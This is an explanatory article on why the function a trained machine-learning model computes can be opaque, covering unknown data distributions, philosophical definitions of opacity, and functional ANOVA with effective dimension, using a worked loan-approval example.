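# Opacity in the function a trained model computes: unknown input-output distributions and high-dimensional dependence

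## What a trained model's function and distribution are

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Someone supplies many cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers come close to the known ones. The finished model can then give answers for new cases. Banks use such models to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to read scans. Chatbots run on similar models trained on text.

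When people call a trained model opaque, or a "black box", they usually mean that nobody can explain the separate roles of its millions or billions of weights. The function those weights compute, meaning which outputs the model gives for which inputs, can also be opaque, for two reasons. First, people know only part of the distribution of inputs and outputs that training fitted the model to, or that the model itself produces. Second, the output may depend on many parts of the input jointly, in a way that can't be separated into a simple effect for each part.

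### From a sample to a function

A hypothetical bank wants to use three yes/no facts about an applicant to predict whether they will repay a loan. Each fact is a feature, or input variable, of the model. The bank has records of 1,000 past loans.

| Steady income | Owns a home | Missed a payment before | Past applicants | Of whom repaid | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 120 | 54 | default | default |
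| no | no | yes | 90 | 18 | default | default |
| no | yes | no | 60 | 36 | repay | repay |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | – | default | repay |
| yes | no | no | 310 | 279 | repay | repay |
| yes | no | yes | 110 | 44 | default | default |
| yes | yes | no | 250 | 235 | repay | repay |
| yes | yes | yes | 60 | 39 | repay | repay |

Supervised learning is learning from cases with known answers. The records are drawn from a joint distribution, written P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of features X and outcome Y. Here it consists of sixteen numbers, one for each row with each outcome, and nobody at the bank knows them. In *Machine Learning*, a survey chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) treat having only samples from an unknown distribution as a defining characteristic of machine learning in practice.

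Training also needs a loss, a number that scores how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Averaged over the whole population, the loss of a function f gives its risk,

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

which the bank cannot compute, because the average runs over the unknown P(X,Y). It can compute the average over its n = 1,000 records, the empirical risk,

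R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes risk as a property of the population and empirical risk as a property of the sample. Training searches for a function with low empirical risk. With eight rows, the bank can do this by hand by predicting the more common outcome in each row. This gives 207 errors in 1,000, and no function makes fewer. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the empirical risk. Both methods produce a learned function, a mapping from inputs to outputs.

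In the bank's case, though, two functions tie for best. Function A predicts repayment when at least two of three signs are favourable (steady income, a home, no missed payment). Function B predicts it for every homeowner, and for anyone else with a steady income and no missed payment. Both make the same 207 errors. They differ only in the fourth row, where the bank has no records, so it cannot use its records to choose between them. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) makes the general point that minimising risk constrains a function only on points from the distribution, and does not distinguish between functions that agree there.

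Everyday talk about "the data" and "the model" runs together four things that the example keeps apart:

- the distribution in the world, which is the sixteen unknown probabilities;
- the training sample, which is the 1,000 records;
- the learned function, which is A or B;
- the inputs met in use, which are the people who apply next year. If the bank starts advertising to homeowners in financial trouble, the fourth row will fill up.

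Each of these can differ from the others. A sample may be unrepresentative of the world by design. Duarte and colleagues describe a classifier, trained on simulated examples, that distinguishes electrons from protons in a particle detector. Physicists commonly train such classifiers on equal numbers of both classes, even where one class is very rare in the real data. Suppose a model trained this way gives a signal a 0.9 probability of being a proton. If only one real signal in a thousand comes from a proton, then by Bayes' theorem the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability below 1 percent. The model still computes the same function, but its output is no longer an accurate probability for real signals.

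A sample also doesn't determine which function training will produce. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models train on the same 200,000 strings of brackets, which fit two rules equally well, one requiring correct nesting and the other requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contains no strings with equal numbers but faulty nesting. A model that learned the nesting rule rejects all such strings, while a model that learned the counting rule accepts them all.

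The same thing happens in realistic systems. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The copies did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but performed differently on tests built to resemble practical use. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a speech-recognition model that differ only in their training seed. Their word error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. Someone who knew only the first result would have no reason to think that the six copies compute different functions.

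### What a classifier encodes and what a language model encodes

The phrase "the joint distribution a model encodes" means different things for different models. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X).

P(X), the input distribution, is how often each combination of feature values occurs. The bank can estimate it from the column of past applicants. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the features. In the fifth row, 279 of 310 applicants repaid, which gives a repayment probability of 90 percent.

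A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, approximates at most P(Y|X), and the loss used in training determines how much of it. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) lists what an ideal model would represent under each common loss. With squared error it is the average of Y given X, with absolute error the median, and with the right-or-wrong loss only the most probable class. Functions A and B are of this last kind, so they give the same output for a row where 90 percent repaid and one where 60 percent did. Recovering the whole of P(Y|X) requires a loss that compares probabilities, such as cross-entropy, which is standard in classification.

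Such a model need not contain P(X). Removing the column of past applicants would leave functions A and B unchanged. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) notes that training does not penalize errors about P(X) in classifiers that model P(Y|X) directly.

Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher who trains a neural network to predict pupils' mathematics grades from all the attributes in a Portuguese school dataset. She wants to know how the expected mathematics grade varies with the language grade alone. The network gives a prediction only for a complete set of attributes, so she has to average its predictions over the other attributes, in the proportions in which they occur among pupils with a given language grade. Those proportions are facts about pupils that the network does not contain, so knowing its function perfectly would not be enough to answer her question.

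A language model is a different case, because it is generative: it assigns probabilities to whole pieces of data. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the construction. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each position gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on everything before it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence:

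P(t₁, t₂, …, t_L) = P(t₁) · P(t₂|t₁) · … · P(t_L|t₁, …, t_{L−1}).

So each step is a classifier with roughly ten thousand or more classes, and together the steps define a joint distribution over texts. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that one can use this distribution to score an existing sentence or to sample new ones. The user's question and the model's answer are parts of the same sequence, so the split between X and Y that defines a classifier depends here only on where one divides the sequence.

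Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of the distribution a language model approximates as that of all the text currently available on Earth. In practice, developers train on a vast subset of this text from the internet, after removing duplicates and harmful material and adjusting the balance between prose, code and mathematics. Many companies do not report the details, so outsiders cannot state the distribution behind their models. The distribution a model produces is also hard to survey. With a vocabulary of 10⁴ tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of length 100, so one can compute the probability of any given sequence but list almost none of them.

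After a chatbot's first round of training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to increase its reward, a score that stands in for human preferences or correct answers. A penalty typically keeps the model close to its starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as redistributing probability within the distribution learned earlier. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that the result is no longer a maximum-likelihood estimate of any data.

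Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured this change in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When models without the later training gave short direct answers, their confidence matched their accuracy well. For example, roughly 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence were right. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this match. A chatbot still assigns a probability to every sequence, but those probabilities should not be read as frequencies in some body of text.

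### Eight rows and a billion rows

A functional description of a model covers what it outputs for each input, but not how it computes those outputs. The last two columns of the bank's table are complete descriptions of this kind. A neural network and a one-line program that both produce column A have the same functional description. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, argues that knowing what a model does in this sense is arguably necessary for understanding it fully, but is not sufficient.

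Anyone can read eight rows. Each further yes/no feature doubles their number.

| Yes/no features | Rows in the table | Reading time at one row per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10²² years |

Thirty features is a modest number for a loan application, and an image has thousands of pixels that each take many values. Both sources of opacity become visible in a table of this size.

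Nobody has seen most rows of a model's input-output table. A million loan records can cover fewer than one in a thousand of the rows for 30 yes-or-no features. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos calculates that with 100 such features, a million examples leave 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ rows whose right answer is unknown. Without further assumptions, no method of filling them in beats a coin flip. The trained model still has an output for every row. Anyone with access can find a given output by querying the model, which means giving it that row's input, but each query fills in only one row.

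This is less hopeless than it sounds because, as Domingos also notes, real inputs are not spread evenly over the table. Images of handwritten digits, for instance, make up a tiny part of the space of all possible images, so most rows never come up and nobody needs to know them. But this helps a person only as far as they know which rows do come up. That depends on the input distribution, which the table of outputs does not contain. An employee who has memorised rule A, for example, still cannot tell how many of next year's applicants it will exclude.

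The other source of opacity would remain even if somebody had every row. The full output column for 30 features, at one bit per row, takes up about 134 megabytes, which fits on any phone. But a person can learn very little from the file unless the rows follow a rule short enough to hold in mind, as A and B each do. Most possible tables follow no such rule, because there are 2 to the power 1,073,741,824 ways to fill in the column and far fewer short descriptions. Domingos observes that the functions people want to learn are not a random draw from these tables. They tend to be smooth or to depend on few features, which is a large part of why machine learning works. Still, a description that is short for a computer can be useless to a person. For example, nobody can recite what a network with ten thousand weights does, even though the network is far more compact than a billion rows.

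The usual obstacle to understanding a function is that the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, which statisticians call an interaction. Function A has this property, since owning a home changes its prediction only when exactly one of the other two signs is favourable. A reader can keep track of interactions among three features, but with thirty binary features, the effect of a single one could in principle differ across 536,870,912 settings of the other twenty-nine.

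### Opaque to whom

A model is opaque to a person who does not know or grasp what matters about it for their purpose. Zednik (2019) holds in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that no system is opaque in itself. The same model may be clear enough for a rejected applicant and opaque to a regulator. The applicant, who asks whether one missed payment made the difference, needs two rows of the table. The regulator, who suspects discrimination, needs the outputs for whole groups of people and the frequency of each combination of features in each group.

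The weights completely determine the learned function, so anyone who has them and the program that runs them can compute the output for any input. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) grants that a neural network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but adds that its formula has no intelligible reading in terms of the thing it models. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a large weight may push the prediction up, down or not at all, depending on all the others. Someone who has the weights is therefore in much the same position as the owner of the 134-megabyte file, and has no record of the input distribution either. Zednik remarks that developers, who normally have the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

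## What philosophers mean by opacity at the level of the function

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition written for computer simulations. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik, who applies this definition to machine learning, reads an element as something like one step in turning an input into an output. A step is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final output. Humphreys also described essential opacity, where the person cannot come to know all the relevant elements. Zednik notes that this limit is practical and depends on the person's time, money and computing power, so better tools may make fewer systems essentially opaque.

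Humphreys also linked opacity to the speed of computers. Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation runs too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards. Speed is irrelevant at the functional level, because a list of inputs and outputs contains no steps.

The rest of the definition applies only in part. It works when someone lacks facts. If a bank employee doesn't know how often each kind of applicant applies, and this matters for her purpose, the model is opaque to her. The definition works less well for the person who has the complete file of outputs for 30 features. He can look up any row, so in one sense he knows every element, but he still can't say what sort of applicant the model rejects. Either "know" has to mean more than "be able to look up", or the definition misses this second source of opacity. The definition also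 doesn't allow for degrees of opacity, so a system counts as opaque to a regulator whether she lacks one relevant fact or all of them.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that in 2021 Humphreys used a different term for deep neural networks, "representationally opaque", because nobody can tell how such a model represents the thing it models. Scientists used to choose the intermediate quantities themselves, for instance by measuring cortical thickness on a brain scan and giving a model that number. Networks now construct such quantities during training, and often no human concept matches them.

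Burrell (2016) gave a diagnosis more specific to machine learning. She named three sources of opacity: companies and states keep systems secret, many people lack technical training, and algorithms operate at a scale that even experts cannot follow. Creel sets aside the first two and quotes Burrell's explanation of the third, a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Model training uses whatever combination of features lowers the loss, and an ordinary loss does not favour combinations that a person could name.

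However, "many dimensions" covers two separate difficulties, the number of features and the interactions among them. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list of sources to eight and gives a remedy for each, such as legislation against secrecy and education against lack of training. One of the eight is complexity, which the paper describes by the number of a system's elements and the interactions among them. A function with ten thousand features is still simple if each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, but nobody may be able to understand a function with only ten features if they all modify one another's effects.

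### Two meanings of "functional"

The word "functional" can mislead readers of this literature because Creel and Räz use it differently. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Räz uses "functional interpretability" for understanding the function that a trained model computes, and considers the model's inner workings only where they help with that. He calls his notion a variety of Creel's, but a person can have either without the other.

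Function A in the bank example predicts repayment when at least two of three signs are favourable. A program could compute it by counting the signs, looking up the answer in a stored table or running a small neural network. Someone who knows the rule but not which program the bank runs understands the function, which is what Räz is after, but not the algorithm, which is what Creel is after. Conversely, someone can know the algorithm but not the function. If a program finds the most similar past applicant and predicts the same outcome, a person can know that whole algorithm without having any idea whom the program will turn down, because this depends on thousands of records.

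Zednik's terms are closer to Räz's. Using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, he separates what a system does from why it does it. Answering "what" means stating the output for each input. Answering "why" means looking in the environment, rather than in the machine, for the regularity that the function tracks. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

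The two questions are less independent than they seem in the story. A photograph of a friendly tank under cloud would have exposed the problem, and the network's output for that photograph is part of what the network does. People thought they knew what it did because they had seen its outputs only for the kinds of input in their sample.

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, use "functional" in another scheme, which has five levels for describing a computing system. The most general, the functional specification level, describes which functions the system computes, and the others cover its procedures, algorithms, code and physical execution. They expect a molecular biologist who uses AI to predict cancer to be content with the functional level, and a computer scientist who checks the system's reliability to want more detail.

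This makes sense for hand-written software, because somebody usually specifies the function before writing the program. But "predicts cancer from genetic data" describes only the task a developer set, and models with the same task can compute different functions, as the six speech-recognition models in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* do. For trained models, then, the most general level of description may be the hardest to specify. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes reducing such confusion by stating both which part of machine learning one wants to explain and which part one uses to explain it.

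### Linear models and decision trees

A person can possess a function without understanding it. Räz takes two tests of understanding from the philosophy of science. A person grasps a function to the extent that they can say how the output would change if an input changed, or can anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. Grasp comes in degrees, and it is more than a feeling of having understood, because other people can check both abilities. Räz then asks why the models that everyone considers easy to understand are easy.

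One is the linear model,

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ,

where β is a constant and each weight w gives the effect of one feature. Raising a feature by one unit changes the output by the same amount everywhere, whatever the values of the other features. A person can therefore build up the whole function from small local changes.

The other is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that divides all possible inputs into regions and gives one prediction for each region. A person can't infer the prediction for one region from the prediction for the next, so they have to start from the overall division and work down. Räz concludes that no single mathematical property makes functions easy to understand. Small trees are in general neither linear nor continuous, and their output need not keep rising or falling as a feature increases. How well a person understands a function depends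 heavily on the form it is written in.

The bank's rule A is easy to state as a score or as a tree. The score gives one point for each favourable sign and predicts repayment at two or more points. The tree takes at most three questions and has six endpoints. With 30 signs and a cut-off of 16, the score is just as easy to state, but a tree for the same rule needs 300,540,195 endpoints. Other rules are easy only as trees. "Judge homeowners by their payment record and everyone else by their income" can be written as a tree with three questions, but no weighted score of the three facts with a cut-off can reproduce it.

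Both kinds of grasp weaken as the function uses more features. A person who understands well how linear models work may still have no overall picture of one with thousands of nonzero weights. Trees have the same problem as they grow, but a small tree can stay readable even when thousands of features are available, because its output depends only on the features it tests. A linear model can stay readable in the same way if most of its weights are zero.

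Räz lists four things that affect how well people can grasp a function: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single feature is, and how many features interact and how complicated those interactions are. Additive models, which allow each feature a curved effect but no interactions, give up some simplicity only in the effects of single features. He warns against treating interactions as decisive, because a small tree can contain interactions among three or more features and still be easy to follow, even though nobody can plot them. He doesn't say how many features are too many, and only experiments with people could establish that.

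### Unknown data and unknown patterns

Räz takes the function as given and leaves out the data. Facchini and Termine partly fill this gap by describing four circumstances in which people cannot access a model's training data. The model's developers may withhold the data for commercial or ethical reasons. The data may be too large and varied for anyone to check. Training may happen in an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to work out afterwards which data influenced the model (their example is Google's Quickdraw). Or developers may have converted the data, usually irreversibly, into a form that suits the network but means nothing to a person.

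Publishing the data would fix only the first of these. None of the four covers the bank, which can read all its records and still doesn't know the distribution they came from. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) comes closer by counting a model as opaque if people know its input data only partly or don't understand the data well enough.

According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Boge (2022) separates opacity about how a deep network learns from opacity about what it learns. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish learning opacity (not understanding how the weights evolve during training) from prediction opacity (not knowing which real-world patterns the learned function encodes). They trace learning opacity to the fact that training is sensitive to the initial weights, is sensitive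 to the training data, and feeds its own results back into the next step. Since removing these properties would change how networks learn, they suggest that some opacity may be irreducible.

In the experiments in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a few well-chosen strings reveal which of two rules a network trained on brackets follows, even to someone who doesn't know why training led to that rule. But this works only because the experimenters knew which two rules to compare. A doctor using a network that reads scans has no such list of candidates. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would help here too, since training directly produces the learned function.

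### Does this opacity matter?

Some philosophers doubt that opacity is much of an obstacle for scientists, who mostly want to understand the world rather than the model. Sullivan (2022) discusses a deep neural network that uses large amounts of medical data to help predict patients' future illnesses. She argues that such a model can help people understand a phenomenon even if the model is complex and opaque. In her view, understanding is limited chiefly by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Researchers reduce it by gathering evidence from outside the model, not by examining how the model works internally. Räz mentions that he and Claus Beisbart have challenged this view.

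Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, accept that many details of a model are irrelevant, as the colour of the ink is on a map. But they distinguish these implementation details from the way a model approximates a function, which can matter as the connections between stations matter on a subway map. They argue that studying how a network's hidden layers transform its inputs can improve people's understanding of the phenomenon being modelled, though they allow that in some contexts these details don't matter either.

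Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that there is no difference in kind here, because relevance always depends on what one is trying to understand. Even the choice of programming language is central to understanding how a model will behave once deployed, since some languages rule out certain faults. A program that draws the New York subway map must get the connections right, and people must know that this is its goal, but they don't need to know how it computes them. She thinks that people generally know enough about the high-level decisions of real models, and that the remaining problem lies outside the model.

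This reply is convincing about code and weights, but less so about the learned function. Anyone can compare the finished subway map with the real network, but nobody can make that kind of comparison for a billion rows. Knowing a trained model's goal also doesn't settle which function it computes.

One of Sullivan's own examples shows the difficulty. Medical researchers built a neural network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, because hospitals were already treating them in a way that kept their risk down. The researchers also wanted to use the model to plan treatment, and for that purpose the rating was badly misleading. The model's link to the world was real, as Sullivan says, but it was a link to patients' risk under existing care, which was the wrong thing for planning treatment. To notice this, someone has to know either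 that the model lowers its estimate for asthma, which is a fact about the function, or that asthma patients in the records died less often, which is a fact about the distribution. So evidence about the link can depend on knowledge that functional opacity takes away.

Computational reliabilism offers another reason to be indifferent to opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes this view, on which researchers may believe a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time under some specified range of conditions. But specifying that range requires some knowledge of the inputs. The speech-recognition models, for example, matched one another only on familiar kinds of recording.

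Shech and Tamir also propose that a machine-learning model helps people understand how the features in the data relate to one another, and that people shouldn't expect causal explanations from it. Sullivan replies that those relations are a means to an end, because a model can suggest a causal hypothesis for further research to test. On either view, somebody has to be able to state the relation. If a model's accuracy comes from a pattern over two hundred features that nobody can put into words, its predictions may still be useful, but researchers get no hypothesis to test. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that the worse the consequences of an error, the more transparency and outside validation a model needs.

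### Symptoms and causes

In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) collects complaints from scientists, for instance that they struggle to predict what their models will output, and asks whether opacity in Humphreys' sense explains them. He finds that this kind of opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and is one of several causes of the complaints. Another is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. He leaves open whether "opacity" should refer to all these difficulties or only to one especially important cause.

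The missing descriptions explain the trouble with the 134-megabyte file better than Humphreys' definition does. The file's owner has every row but lacks a rule such as "at least two of three". Whether such a rule exists depends on the function, and conceptual analysis can't establish that. Räz puts deep networks at the difficult end of all four of his scales because they usually take many inputs, have many weights, are highly non-linear and capture interactions among many features. The inputs and weights are easy to count, but the counts don't show how many features a particular network's output depends on jointly, since a network with a million weights can compute rule A. If most learned functions are like rule A, researchers can hope to find the descriptions that Beisbart says are missing. If they are more like a table filled in at random, no description is short enough for a person to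 grasp. Every definition of opacity discussed here is compatible with both possibilities.

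## Mathematics of splitting a function into simpler dependencies

Functions between the extremes of rule A and a table filled in at random differ in how much each feature affects the output on its own. The standard way to measure this in statistics is to write the function as a sum of terms that each depend on only some of the features, then compare the sizes of the terms. The results are theorems, so they hold for every function and input distribution that meets their assumptions, but they cannot show which functions training produces.

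### Averaging over the other features

For a function f of d features, the functional ANOVA decomposition (the name comes from "analysis of variance") is

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, x₂, …, x_d).

Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is an interaction between two features. Interactions of three or more features follow, up to a single term that involves all d features. Each subset of the features has one term, including the constant for the empty subset, so there are 2ᵈ terms.

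Many different splits satisfy this formula. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Schmid, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example f = x₁ + x₁x₂. The main effect can be x₁ and the interaction x₁x₂, or the main effect can be x₁/2 and the interaction x₁/2 + x₁x₂. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that moving part of an effect between terms in this way leaves every prediction unchanged, so seemingly contradictory models can represent the same function.

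The ANOVA decomposition removes this freedom by fixing a recipe for each term, which Hoeffding published in 1948 for independent features:

- f₀ = E[f(X)]
- fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ] − f₀
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Xⱼ = xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

E stands for an average over the input distribution. To find a feature's main effect at a given value, one holds the feature at that value, averages the output over all the other features, and subtracts the overall average. For a pair, one holds both features fixed, averages over the rest, and subtracts the overall average and the two main effects. Larger groups work the same way. Owen (1998), in *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo*, justifies the subtractions by parsimony, on the principle that anything a smaller group of features can account for should be attributed to that group.

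Owen's example is f = 30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂, with two independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The recipe gives a constant of 41, main effects of 12(x₁ − 0.5) and 2(x₂ − 0.5), and an interaction of −16(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). Going from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 adds 10 to the output when x₁ is 0 and subtracts 6 when x₁ is 1, with an average change of 2 over all values of x₁. Someone who read the effect of x₂ off the original formula would probably say 10, which is five times the average.

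When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Each term then has a share of the total,

S_u = Var(f_u) / Var(f),

where u is the group of features in the term. These shares are called Sobol indices, and Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, uses them to estimate how much single variables or groups of variables influence a model's output. In Owen's example, x₁ alone has 85 percent of the variance, x₂ alone 2 percent and the interaction 13 percent. A feature's total index adds up all the terms that contain it. For x₂ this is 15 percent, so most of its influence comes through the interaction.

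### AND and XOR

Two functions show how different the shares can be. Both take two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
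| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

In each row, the last four columns add up to the output. The two main effects and the interaction are each either −0.25 or +0.25, so each has a variance of 1/16. The variance of AND is 3/16, and each of these terms accounts for a third of it.

The XOR of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its average is 0.5. The output is 1 half the time whether x₁ is 0 or 1, so the main effect of x₁ is zero. The main effect of x₂ is zero for the same reason, so the interaction accounts for all the variance. Someone who studied one bit at a time, averaging over the other, would conclude that neither had any influence on the output, although together they determine it.

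A parity function computes whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, and XOR is the smallest nontrivial example. For the parity of thirty independent fair bits, the single term of order 30 accounts for all the variance. Someone who knows twenty-nine of the bits still has only an even chance of guessing the output.

Yet parity takes one short sentence to state, as does an AND of ten bits, which is 1 only if all ten bits are 1. If the bits are independent and fair, the AND's 1,023 non-constant terms all have the same variance, so the ten main effects together account for about 1 percent of the variance. The order of the interactions is therefore a poor guide to how hard a function is to understand once someone has been told the rule, but a better guide to how little a person can learn by looking at a few features at a time, which is the usual situation with a trained model.

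The bank's two rules differ in only one row, but their variance is divided very differently. If the three facts about applicants were independent and each equally likely to be true or false, rule A would have 25 percent of its variance in each main effect, none in the pairwise interactions and 25 percent in the three-way interaction. Rule B would have 60 percent in home ownership alone and about 7 percent in each of the other six terms.

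### Effective dimension

Writing a function as a sum of 2ᵈ terms simplifies it only if most of the terms are negligible. For 30 yes/no features, the full sum has over a billion terms, as many as the table of inputs and outputs has rows. If only the constant, the main effects and the pairs matter, 466 terms remain.

Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen (1997), in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, wanted to explain why a numerical method worked so well on financial problems with hundreds of inputs. They defined the effective dimension of a function in two senses. In the superposition sense it is the smallest number s for which the terms of order s or lower hold at least 99 percent of the variance:

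Σ Var(f_u) ≥ 0.99 · Var(f), summing over all groups u of one to s features.

A function's effective dimension in the truncation sense is the smallest s for which the terms that use only the first s features hold 99 percent of the variance. It measures how many features matter and depends on the order in which they are listed. Effective dimension in the superposition sense measures how many features matter jointly. An additive function of 360 features has a superposition dimension of 1, but its truncation dimension can be 360. Numerical analysts still use both definitions, for instance in *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025).

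One financial problem was to value a mortgage-backed security from 360 random interest rates, one for each month over thirty years. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (Owen, 2017) reports that about 99.96 percent of the variance came from main effects, so the superposition dimension was 1. A function can evidently have hundreds of inputs and hardly any interactions between them. This function came from a financial model rather than from training, so only measurements can show how closely trained models resemble it.

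Owen explains the 99 percent threshold by the efficiency of numerical integration. A method that handles the low-order terms much better than random sampling does can be up to 100 times as efficient overall. The last 1 percent may still matter for other purposes. Suppose a credit score is additive, except that the model always rejects the one applicant in 1,024 who has a particular combination of ten facts. The score can still have an effective dimension of 1, because such a rare exception adds very little variance.

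Effective dimension also depends on the input distribution. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018) shows that, for a product of independent features with the same mean and standard deviation, low-order terms capture more of the variance as the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean. An AND of ten independent bits is such a product. Its effective dimension is 9 when each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When each bit is 1 with probability 0.99, the paper's formula attributes 95.5 percent of the variance to main effects and another 4.3 percent to pairwise interactions, so the same function has an effective dimension of 2.

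The two sources of opacity are linked because someone who doesn't know the input distribution cannot say how much of a function's variation comes from interactions, even with the full table of outputs. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) treats this as a practical problem. The functional ANOVA decomposition is unique once analysts choose one distribution, but in environmental and climate science they may have no good grounds for choosing one.

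Owen describes an alternative, the anchored decomposition, which needs no input distribution. It defines every effect as a departure from a chosen reference input, so the result depends on that choice. For AND with the reference (0, 0), switching on either bit alone changes nothing, so the whole function is interaction. With the reference (1, 1), switching off either bit changes the output from 1 to 0, so both bits have main effects.

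### Correlated features

Real features are rarely independent. Suppose the two bits are still 0 or 1 equally often but now agree 90 percent of the time. AND is then 1 with probability 0.9 when x₁ is 1, and always 0 when x₁ is 0. The variance of this conditional average is 0.2025 and the variance of AND is 0.2475, so x₁ gets a first-order share of about 82 percent. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 82 percent. The two add up to 164 percent, so they can't be shares of the variance of AND.

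Knowing one bit now gives information about the other, so each main effect includes much of what the other bit contributes. The interaction term, computed by subtraction, corrects for this double counting. It is +0.45 when both bits are 0 and −0.35 when both are 1, and its variance is 67 percent of the total. XOR does not have this problem, because its average is 0.1 whichever value x₁ has.

Averaging as if the bits were independent restores the three equal thirds, but it gives half the weight to inputs where the bits disagree, which occur only one time in ten. Hooker raised this objection in *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007), arguing that common diagnostics can put too much emphasis on regions of very low probability. A trained model has seen few or no examples there, so its outputs may be poor extrapolations. Shapley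 values, a popular kind of feature attribution, involve the same choice of whether to account for the correlation.

Hooker's repair keeps the actual input distribution and changes the recipe. It requires that

E[f_u(X) · f_v(X)] = 0 whenever v is a smaller group contained in u.

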